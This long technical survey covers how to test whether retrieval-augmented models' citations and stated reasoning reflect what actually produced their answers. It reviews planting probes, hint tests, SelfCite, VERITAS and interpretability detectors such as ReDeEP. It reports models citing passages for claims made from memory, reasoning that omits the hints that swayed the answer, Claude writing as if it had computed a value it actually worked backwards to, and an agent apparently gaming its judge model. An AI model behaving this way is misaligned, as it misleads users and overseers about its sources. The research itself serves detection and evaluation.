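ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks a model to answer from retrieved passages and cite them sentence by sentence. Evaluators often score such citations with an entailment model, a small model trained to predict whether one text implies another. The usual measures are

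citation recall = statements that their cited passages support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the shop's agent makes four statements about returning the headphones. It cites the returns policy for the 30-day window and again for free postage, and the policy supports both. For the refund to the original card, it cites a payments page that supports the statement and a page of opening hours that doesn't. For its claim that the customer must phone first, it cites a contact page that gives only the phone number. Recall is 3/4, precision is 3/5 and F1 is 2/3.

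A judge model can replace the entailment model. LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for questions about long documents, uses GPT-4o for scoring and gives partial credit when the cited text partly supports a statement.

These averages depend on which statements have citations. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer could have perfect citation precision even though it attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to "three months", the only fact the user asked for.

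Citation errors can also arise when several agents pass text to one another, as in systems that write long research reports. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes checking each agent against its own inputs. An agent should write only what its cited inputs support and should carry their citations forward. Because the method assumes those inputs are sound, it can locate the agent that introduced an unsupported statement, but it still checks only whether the inputs support what the agent wrote.

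### Support without influence

A model can state the refund window as "30 days" from memory, then find a passage with that figure and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The passage supports the statement, so even a perfect support checker would approve the citation. Some harnesses do this by design, with the model writing an answer first and a separate search then finding passages to cite. Those citations show where a reader can verify the answer, but not where the model got it.

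Abbas and colleagues measured how often models cite passages for claims made from memory. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original figure after they changed it in the passages. In the four models with 3 billion or more parameters, 89 to 100% of these claims had a citation, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims that followed the passages. In one answer, Qwen2.5-7B dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave 1952.

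They then tested whether entailment models could tell the two kinds of claim apart. Across four entailment models and six answering models, the average AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail in ordinary use, but it can't fully explain this result, because the edit had removed the original figure from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed figure, so a text search would have caught them all. The entailment models apparently failed to detect a changed number in a passage that was otherwise on topic. For figures such as refund windows, searching the cited passage for the number is a useful additional check.

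### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues devised a three-step test for post-rationalisation in 2024. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same.

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited statement into a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

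The model was Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries that can be answered from Wikipedia. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". When it was added to a passage that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages that the model had cited for something else, and 12% for random passages. These figures cover only the 63 to 70% of cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

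Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. Strictly, they measured how often planted words attracted a citation.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question came with five passages, and every sentence of the answer had to end with exactly one citation. They planted the four consecutive words from the statement that had the most characters in total.

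In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

The study has three variants, which differ in where the words go:

- Relevant but uncited: a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. This is the main measure.
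- Cited elsewhere: a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence.
- Random: a passage from another question, which takes the place of an uncited one.

A raw rate counts every citation of the altered passage, including any that the model would have made without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate in a control run, which uses the same context with the words left out:

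attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

The control rate in the main variant is necessarily zero, because leaving out the added words restores the original context. With random sampling switched off, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that statement. The random variant needed new control runs, because the model might cite an out-of-place passage even without the added words. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

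The model often rewords its answer, so the researchers found the new sentence that shared the most words with the original and counted only its citation. They also dropped the original probe's filter that kept a case only if the four planted words reappeared in the new answer. Those four words reappeared in 60 to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted.

The table gives attributable rates in percentage points.

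| Dataset | Relevant but uncited | Random | Cited elsewhere, counting any citation | Cited elsewhere, counting only the same statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

In the main variant, planted words moved between one in eleven and one in seven citations on the three datasets built from Wikipedia. The rate was lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and has longer answers, but the results don't show which difference explains this. A team should therefore run the probe on its own documents before quoting a rate.

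The negative column is an artefact of how passages were selected and citations counted. In this variant, the researchers altered only passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, then counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. The control rate was therefore 100%, and planting words could only lower it. Without that control, the raw rates of 79 to 90% could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only the citation on the planted statement, the control rate fell to almost zero and a real effect appeared, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked specifically at citations for the planted statement, so this artefact doesn't explain their 55%.

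The control doesn't explain the fall from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions either, since it subtracted nothing there. Khan and Bhuyan used a different model, different planted words and a different counting rule, and any of these could be responsible. Adding any four words might sometimes make a model switch passages, especially when several contain the answer. Their control didn't test for this, but planting four unrelated words would show how much of the 14% depends on the wording.

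### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model. Those groups trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and based the reward mainly on whether the final answer was right. The table shows attributable rates for the main variant.

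| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training brought no detectable improvement. R-Search was worse than the original model on all four datasets, but only the RAGTruth difference of 3.0 points (interval 1.2 to 4.8) was clearly more than chance. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible.

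It is unsurprising that citations did not improve, because the reward never depended on them. The results may not carry over to the same agents when they can search. The agents had learned to search over several turns, but in this test they had to answer at once from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions from Natural Questions and 52% of those from QAMPARI.

### What a moved citation proves

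Suppose the support agent cites the returns policy for "30 days". A tester then adds "30 days after delivery" to the shipping page, and the agent cites that page instead. This change doesn't show that the original citation was unfaithful.

After the edit, the shipping page does contain the words, and the prompt may have told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan accept that some citations could have moved because the model followed that instruction, and they haven't checked by hand how many. The model could also have taken the figure from the policy in the first run and from the shipping page in the second, and cited faithfully both times.

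A model might also take its answer from one passage and choose the citation by a separate, cruder process. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on shortcuts such as matching the entities mentioned. A citation chosen this way would still be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition if the policy influenced the answer, but only by luck. A citation that stays in place may be unfaithful, because a model answering from memory could cite the best-matching passage every time.

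The probe is therefore better evidence about how a model picks citations than about the source of any one answer. Testing a particular citation requires the contradicted condition, with the fact changed in every copy. Abbas and colleagues made their edits this way and traced far less than 57% of claims to memory, but the two figures measure different things. Their share also depends on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years, probably because the model rejected the less believable dates.

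### SelfCite

A developer who wants citations to name what caused a statement can measure how much the cited text affected the statement and reward the model accordingly. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of the drop and hold scores as the reward, calculated for all the sentences that a statement cites. The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context isn't. One version of SelfCite has the model propose ten sets of citations for each statement and keeps the set with the highest reward. The other trains the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the winning citations to its original ones.

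The starting model, LongCite-8B, had already been trained to cite and scored an average F1 of 73.8 on LongBench-Cite. Choosing among ten candidates raised this to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, using 256 removals and a related model, scored 68.9. In one report summary, LongCite-8B cited sentences 303, 305 and 306 instead of 302, 303 and 306, and selecting by the reward gave the correct set.

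A model can usually raise its reward just by citing more sentences. When the researchers trained on the winning citations without correcting for length, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on one of the five datasets fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Padding the losing citations with random nearby sentences removed the advantage of length, and F1 rose to 71.5.

These scores come from GPT-4o judging support, so they show that rewarding influence improves support. They don't show how often the new citations name the true cause. There is also reason to expect trouble when the model remembers the answer. Suppose the probability of "30 days" is 0.95 with the policy and 0.10 without it. Citing the policy then earns log(0.95 ÷ 0.10), or 2.25. If memory keeps the probability at 0.90 without the policy, the same citation earns 0.05 and a citation of the opening hours earns −0.05. The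 reward still ranks the policy first, but by a margin so small that noise could reverse it. (A harness could treat a reward near zero as a reason to leave out the citation, though duplicated passages would also need checking.)

### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text often mentions sources. Researchers test whether it mentions what influenced the answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line that favors a different answer from the one it chose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, a judge checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023, as did Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, and both found that the reasoning often leaves out the hint.

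Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the finding with three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, and in close to 100% when the hint was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of example questions.

They dispute what this means, because a short text can't list everything that affected a model's answer, so reasoning may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The reasoning had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint. They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it. In the refund case, an outdated page might lead an agent to reason about generous return policies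 and settle on 60 days without mentioning the page.

Their other argument is weaker. They generated 128 outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k outputs mentions the hint. For one model given the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. But if each output has only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Someone investigating a failure usually has one trace, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. For the metadata and formatting hints, extra outputs made little difference.

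Hints can also enter through the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts sentences into a model's reasoning, for example a remark that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The paper reports that models don't disclose this influence. This matters for agents because a harness may feed an agent's earlier notes back to it as if they were its current reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) regenerates the rest of the output from different points in the reasoning and compares the answers to find where a hint takes effect.

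### Checking a search agent's reasoning against its results

A search agent's trace alternates between reasoning, queries and results, so a judge can compare each part with the next. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces three such comparisons and a training method, VERITAS. The comparisons test whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. A judge model scored the first two, and a text search for the answer scored the third. The results below are for HotpotQA.

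| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows reasoning | Reasoning uses results | Answer follows reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with an added reward for format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents are about equally accurate, but their reasoning scores differ widely. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent ignored its results. In the traces the researchers read, the second version of Search-R1 often went straight to its next query without discussing what it had found, but the new query might still have depended on those results. Conversely, an agent could summarise a passage carefully and then answer from memory. The comparisons check whether the written trace is consistent, which is a form of support, but not whether the results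 influenced what the agent did.

VERITAS adds these scores to the reward during training. Across seven benchmarks, the best version raised Search-R1's reasoning score, which measures how well it uses results, from 60.8% to 69.7%, and its accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in accuracy is small, but it was measured against reference answers. The gain in the reasoning score is harder to interpret because the same small judge supplied both the training reward and the final score. Applying the reward from the start of training raised the reasoning score to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to satisfy the judge without reasoning better.

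### When a self-report is useful

A self-report helps most when a tester can check it against the records. If an agent's report cites the returns policy as the source of the refund window, but the final prompt doesn't contain that policy, the report is false.

Details that only one source could supply are also good evidence. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the edited figure from the passages and the original figure, and flagged the source as looking wrong. In the shop example, the equivalent would be "The policy says 14 days, although the usual window is 30". A model could hardly write this without using the edited policy, and the "30" must come from outside it. Smaller models almost never gave such answers, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way.

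An agent's admission that it used a source is weaker evidence than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may mention a hint only at the end of its reasoning, when it compares the hint with an answer it has already reached. But an admission does help the tester choose what to withhold first. If an agent writes "following the help page, I'll allow 60 days", the tester can remove the help page and see whether the answer changes.

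Asking a model to explain its sources before it answers can change the answer. In an experiment on housing preferences, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices. A tester who adds "explain which document you are using" to the prompt may therefore be studying a different answer from the one that went wrong. It is safer to keep the original run unchanged and ask afterwards in a copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did with their broken search tool. Asking several times may turn up sources that a single explanation leaves out, and all of them can go on the list of passages to remove or edit.

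## Reading the model's internal activity for signs of copying or recall

When the refund policy and the model's memory agree, copying "30 days" differs from recalling it in the model's internal computation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record that computation, so the main difficulty is interpreting it.

### How a transformer produces one token

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 of them. In each layer, attention heads first add information from earlier tokens to the vector. A feed-forward block then adds something that it computes from that one vector alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream:

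after attention = start of layer + sum of the heads' outputs

end of layer = after attention + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to vectors from middle layers. Suppose an agent has written "You can return them within" and is about to write "30". The lens might give "30" a probability of 0.02 after layer 10, 0.40 after layer 20 and 0.95 after layer 32. An investigator would then look for the source of the figure in the layers where its probability rises. These readings are approximate because the middle layers may encode information differently from the last layer.

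### Heads that copy and blocks that recall

Only attention can move information from the policy to the position where the model writes its answer, so a copied "30" has to pass through attention heads. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that some heads, called copying heads, make the tokens they attend to more likely to appear next. In the same year, Geva and colleagues described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the vector acts as a key and the block adds the corresponding stored value. Later experiments changed the facts that models state by intervening on these blocks. Together, these results suggest a simple division in which heads copy from the context and feed-forward blocks supply learned facts.

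*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) traces the search for the heads that matter. Researchers in 2024 hid a short statement in a long text, asked the model for it, and found that a small set of "retrieval heads" did the copying. QRHead, from 2025, selects heads by their attention in relation to the query, using more realistic tasks. Lookback Lens, a detector that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, takes a simpler measurement from each head:

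lookback ratio = attention to the context ÷ (attention to the context + attention to the model's own new text).

A linear classifier then predicts hallucination from these ratios. A low ratio means the model is attending mostly to its own words, but a high ratio doesn't show that it used what it attended to.

The division between heads and feed-forward blocks is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Heads can carry remembered facts. For example, when the model recalls an attribute at a person's name, heads can move it to the end of the sentence. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that in the small model Hymba-1.5B, certain heads were consistently active in tasks that required learned facts, while activity was spread more widely in tasks that required reading. Feed-forward blocks also process what the heads have copied.

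*Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li and colleagues in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles when the conflict between document and memory changed slightly. Changing one head therefore may not reliably push a model towards either source, and the combined effect of several changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects.

Recall also depends on the context. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, six models did not use an answer they had learned when the prompt contained extra text, even irrelevant text. A recording of the model recalling "30" in a closed-book run may therefore be a poor guide to how it recalls the figure when the prompt contains ten documents.

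### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) based the hallucination detector in *ReDeEP* on this division. They studied cases where the retrieved passages are accurate and relevant but the answer contradicts them or adds unsupported claims. The detector uses two scores, meant to measure the model's use of the context and its use of memory.

The external context score (ECS) belongs to one attention head and one token of the answer. For the token "30", the calculation goes as follows:

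1. Find the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from this head.
2. Average the last-layer vectors of those tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between that average and the last-layer vector for "30". Vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) belongs to one layer. It applies the logit lens just before and just after the feed-forward block and measures how far the block changed the predicted probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

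PKS = JSD(prediction before the block, prediction after the block).

To score a whole answer, ReDeEP averages over its tokens, selects copying heads and late feed-forward blocks that correlate with hallucination, and combines them:

hallucination score = α × (sum of PKS over the selected blocks) − β × (sum of ECS over the selected heads).

The weights α and β are positive and come from a regression. A second version scores longer chunks of text instead of tokens and uses a separate model to compare their meaning.

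In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average ECS for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Late feed-forward blocks had a higher PKS for the hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether the heads had attended to the right part of the document when the model hallucinated. It judged that they had in 77.5% of cases, so the model usually seems to have lost the information after attending to it. Checking attention alone would then be misleadingly reassuring.

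The formulas show why neither score can establish whether the model used the policy in the refund case. ECS measures whether the attended text resembles the output, which is closer to checking that the text supports the answer than that it contributed to it. The score can be high even if the model recalls "30" while a head happens to attend to "30 days" in the policy.

PKS measures a change in the prediction, so it misses a fact that memory supplies after attention has already copied it. Suppose the probability of "30" is 0.20 before a feed-forward block and 0.90 after it. With all other tokens grouped together, the JSD is about 0.28 (using natural logarithms). If copying has already raised the probability to 0.90 and the block raises it to 0.95, the JSD is only 0.005, even though the block could contain the same fact in both cases.

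One of the paper's results fits this calculation. Sun and colleagues compared hallucinated answers with truthful answers that the model could also give without any documents, and the truthful answers had lower parametric knowledge scores. They interpret this as the model relying more on the context when it knows the answer. That is possible, but agreement between the context and the model's own knowledge would also lower the score. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of truthfulness, because it didn't include truthful answers that the model hadn't known.

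### What ReDeEP's interventions tested

Sun and colleagues tested for a causal effect by altering the components. They replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise, and did the same to other heads in the same layers for comparison. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the output of the five feed-forward blocks most related to hallucination by ten, with blocks in neighbouring layers as the comparison. They measured how much each change lowered the probability the model assigned to a set of truthful answers. Altering the selected heads and blocks had a significantly larger effect than altering the others.

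This is good evidence that these components matter for truthful answers, but weaker evidence that memory caused the hallucinations, because the experiments damaged the computation behind correct answers and did not repair incorrect ones. Disrupting a head that helps the model read would make correct answers less likely, regardless of what normally causes the model's errors. Multiplying a block's output by ten also takes the model far outside its usual operation.

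Another method, AARF, tries to reduce hallucinations as the model generates its answer. When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward blocks before the model continues. GPT-4o rated answers with this adjustment somewhat better than answers without it. Since AARF changes both kinds of component together, an improvement doesn't show which one was at fault. It also doesn't show whether the original error came from a guess or from the model's memory, because stronger copying could correct either.

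### Detection results and an independent check

The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers, using the better version of ReDeEP in each case. RAGTruth and Dolly are collections of answers labelled for hallucination.

| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | Best other method | ReDeEP, Dolly | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
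| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP came first throughout, but its lead on RAGTruth was small. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, re-ran the chunk version and got similar results on RAGTruth, 0.747 for the 7B model and 0.798 for the 13B model. On TRIVIA+, their new benchmark with human labels and contexts of up to 94,000 characters, the scores fell to 0.593 and 0.600. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging from the text alone, scored 0.766 on the same benchmark.

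Part of the fall in scores comes from a memory limit. ReDeEP's code stores the full table of attention weights, which grows with the square of the text's length, and 14 to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics card had. Chen and colleagues gave those responses a neutral score of 0.5. The Llama models were also processing answers generated by other models, but this probably isn't the main reason for the fall, because the same change on RAGTruth lowered the scores only to 0.737 and 0.727.

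### InterpDetect

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, applied the chunk version of ReDeEP's scores to a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6b, and to questions about company financial reports. They could not reproduce the correlation between copying heads and the external context score in Qwen, so instead of selecting copying heads, they used every head and layer. The model has 28 layers of 16 heads, which gives 448 context scores and 28 memory scores for each sentence of an answer. They then narrowed these 476 inputs to 341 and trained four standard classifiers on them.

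A hallucination detector called LettuceDetect labelled the training answers, and two language models checked its labels. The researchers kept an answer only if at least one of the two models agreed with LettuceDetect, which left 1,852 answers containing 7,799 sentences. The best classifier, a support vector machine, reached an F1 of 76.6% on held-out sentences.

They flagged a whole answer if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. They tested this on answers from Qwen and from GPT-4.1 mini, running the GPT-4.1 mini answers through Qwen to get the internal scores. The table shows F1 on whole answers.

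| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6b | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| RAGAS | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6b as judge | 31.5% | 44.8% |

The comparison with the last row is impressive, since the same tiny model was a poor judge when asked directly. However, InterpDetect gets its F1 mainly by flagging a lot. On the GPT-4.1 mini answers, it caught 94% of the hallucinations, but 37% of its warnings were false. Language models also supplied the labels, so the figures partly measure agreement with other automatic detectors. The method computes scores from only one base model and covers one subject. The researchers work for Pegasi AI, a start-up.

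Its success on GPT-4.1 mini's answers is useful for detection but raises doubts about the causal interpretation. The scores came from Qwen's layers, so they can't measure whether GPT-4.1 mini copied or recalled a figure, yet they predicted hallucination about as well as they did for Qwen's own text. Tan and colleagues argue that any grounded answer should lead a model to rely more on the context than on memory, so one model can stand in for another. A simpler explanation is that the scores partly reflect how well the answer fits the document, which a second model can assess without information about how the first produced the answer.

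### Why detecting an error doesn't identify its cause

These datasets label whether the documents support an answer, but not where an unsupported answer came from. A detector can therefore score well by using anything that tends to accompany unsupported answers, such as uncertainty or a hard question. In the refund case, a good detector should flag a wrong "14 days" whether it came from memory or from the exception for opened software, but rewriting the policy might fix only the second error. If the agent copies "60 days" from an outdated page, the detector should not flag it, because the page supports the answer.

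In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) similarly criticize ReDeEP for showing that its scores relate to hallucination but not that they relate to the actual use of context or memory. Their context score compares the model's next-token predictions when it is given the retrieved documents with its predictions when it is given random ones. A large difference suggests that the retrieved documents matter. Their memory score uses the logit lens to measure how many layers the model takes to settle on its final token, on the assumption that changes in late layers add internal knowledge.

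LUMINA tested these measures on four models and over 65,000 tokens, and the results matched all four predictions. The context score was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score was higher without documents, and higher when the model turned structured data into prose than when it summarised. LUMINA also achieved an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG, a set of hallucinated answers.

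These checks go further than ReDeEP's, but they compare averages. With so many tokens, even a small average difference is easy to detect, but it may not identify the source of any single answer. A model may also settle late because the documents are hard to combine. A stricter test would use answers whose source an experimenter has already established, such as those that switched to an edited figure in Abbas and colleagues' work.

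Even the direction of the memory signal seems to depend on the measure and the task. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the vector that each feed-forward block adds when Llama models write a citation number in a long report. The additions were larger for correct citations than for incorrect ones, which goes against the idea that strong feed-forward activity is a sign of error. This doesn't strictly contradict ReDeEP, because the size of an addition differs from its effect on the predicted words, and a citation number isn't a fact like "30".

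They also measured whether the additions from attention and from the feed-forward blocks pointed in the same direction. Closer agreement was associated with correct citations in the 3B model, but the best classifier for the 8B model associated correct citations with less agreement. A rule learned from one model could therefore mislead an investigator working on another from the same family.

FACTUM's best AUROC on the 8B model was 0.737. Perplexity, a basic measure of how unlikely the text was under the model's own predictions, reached 0.670, and a version of ReDeEP's scores reached at most 0.613. But only about a third of FACTUM's warnings on that model were correct, and the study had only 107 incorrect citations from it. Dassen and colleagues didn't alter any of the model's components, so their explanation that memory confirms what the model reads remains a hypothesis.

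Another approach trains the detector as part of the model. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 93.8% when the context contradicted what the model had learned, but 69.3% when there was no context. A detector validated on questions with documents may therefore miss made-up answers when the search returns nothing.

### Known entities and the default refusal

Heads and feed-forward blocks each do many things at once. To separate these functions, researchers train a second network to express a model's activity as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a request for help. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, connects the active features into a graph from the words of the prompt to a token of the answer. Researchers then weaken or strengthen a feature to check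 whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

One of these graphs concerns invented answers. Claude's features that favour declining to answer are active by default. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* summarises the finding that features for known entities suppress this refusal. When someone asks about a familiar person, the known-entity features become active and the model answers.

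The model can go wrong when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Suppose the customer bought her headphones from a famous shop, and the search fails to return the shop's policy. The shop's name could activate the known-entity features and turn off the refusal, although the model never learned the refund window. The model still has to write something after "within", and "30 days" is a likely phrase. Anthropic's researchers propose that many hallucinations begin with this kind of misfire. This differs from relying on a false memory, because the model may have no memory of the shop's policy.

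Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B. Steering these features could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes of unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The forum post adds a case where the model recognized an entity but was wrong about it. Asked in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked on this false belief.

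Circuit tracing can also find an influence that the model's written reasoning hides. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the user's 4 to a cosine of about 0.8, though it wrote as if it had calculated 0.8. Weakening the features for the user's answer moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's reasoning ended at those instead. An agent could similarly work backwards from a customer's remark such as "it's 60 days, isn't it?"

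These graphs show what information moved through attention, but not why the heads attended to one place rather than another. If an agent copies "60 days" from an outdated page with the current policy beside it, the graph might lead back to the outdated page without explaining why the model used that page instead of the current one. In the cosine example, the researchers also started with a good idea of what they would find, which someone investigating an ordinary failure may not have.

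### One token, three explanations

The table shows the readings expected at the token "30" if the simple division between heads and feed-forward blocks were true. None of them are measured results.

| Reading or change | Copied from the policy | Recalled | Copied and recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to "30" in the policy | Strong | Weak, or strong if the model checks the policy | Strong |
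| External context score | High | Possibly high, because the policy agrees | High |
| Parametric knowledge score | Low | High | Low if the copy arrives first |
| Logit lens | "30" rises after attention | "30" rises after feed-forward blocks | "30" rises after either or both |
| Disrupting the copying heads | "30" becomes unlikely | Little change | Little change |
| Weakening the recall blocks | Little change | "30" becomes unlikely | Little change |

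The first three rows barely distinguish a copied figure from one that the model both copied and recalled. The last two rows do better, but either route alone may be enough to produce the figure, just as either of two passages may be, so the tester also has to disable both routes together. Doing so could damage the model's ability to write anything sensible, so the test also needs a control, such as checking that the model still completes an unrelated sentence.

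A more targeted test moves activity from one run into another. The tester changes the policy to 21 days, runs the model and saves what the copying heads output at the answer position. They then insert those outputs into the original run, where the policy gives 30, in place of the heads' own. If the answer becomes "21 days", the heads can carry the figure from the policy to the answer. As with editing the policy, this doesn't prove that the model needed the heads to produce the original "30".

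A recalled figure can also look like a copied one. If the model recalls "30" at the shop's name and an attention head carries it forward, the logit lens will show a rise for "30" after attention. The investigator should therefore check whether the head was attending to the policy or to the name.

### Which studies changed the model's components

InterpDetect, FACTUM and Lookback Lens only observe the model's activity. LUMINA changes the documents but not the model's components. The scores from these methods can suggest which components to examine, but showing that a component affected an answer requires altering that component.

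*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reviews several studies that intervened on a model's internal activity. Jin and colleagues disabled selected attention heads to make models rely more on the context or on memory. SpARE adjusts features that correlate with the choice between the two sources. In models they had trained to choose between context and memory, Minder and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that continuously controls how strongly the model follows its context. The newer *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) tests whether the answer follows the document or the model's memory after each of two interventions. One disables feed-forward blocks, and the other stops the tokens that name an entity from attending to the retrieved text in a growing number of layers.

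Most of these experiments use a document that contradicts the model's memory, because the answer then shows which source the model used. In the original refund run the two agree, so a component that resolves conflicts between them may have little effect. *To Copy or Not to Copy* also states in its title that copying is easier to induce than recall. A failed attempt to push a model towards memory is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to recall.

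### When the model is available only through an API

A provider's API returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Without the model's attention weights and internal vectors, a customer can't compute ReDeEP's scores, apply the logit lens, trace a circuit or disable a head. The provider's staff could do so, as Anthropic's did with Claude.

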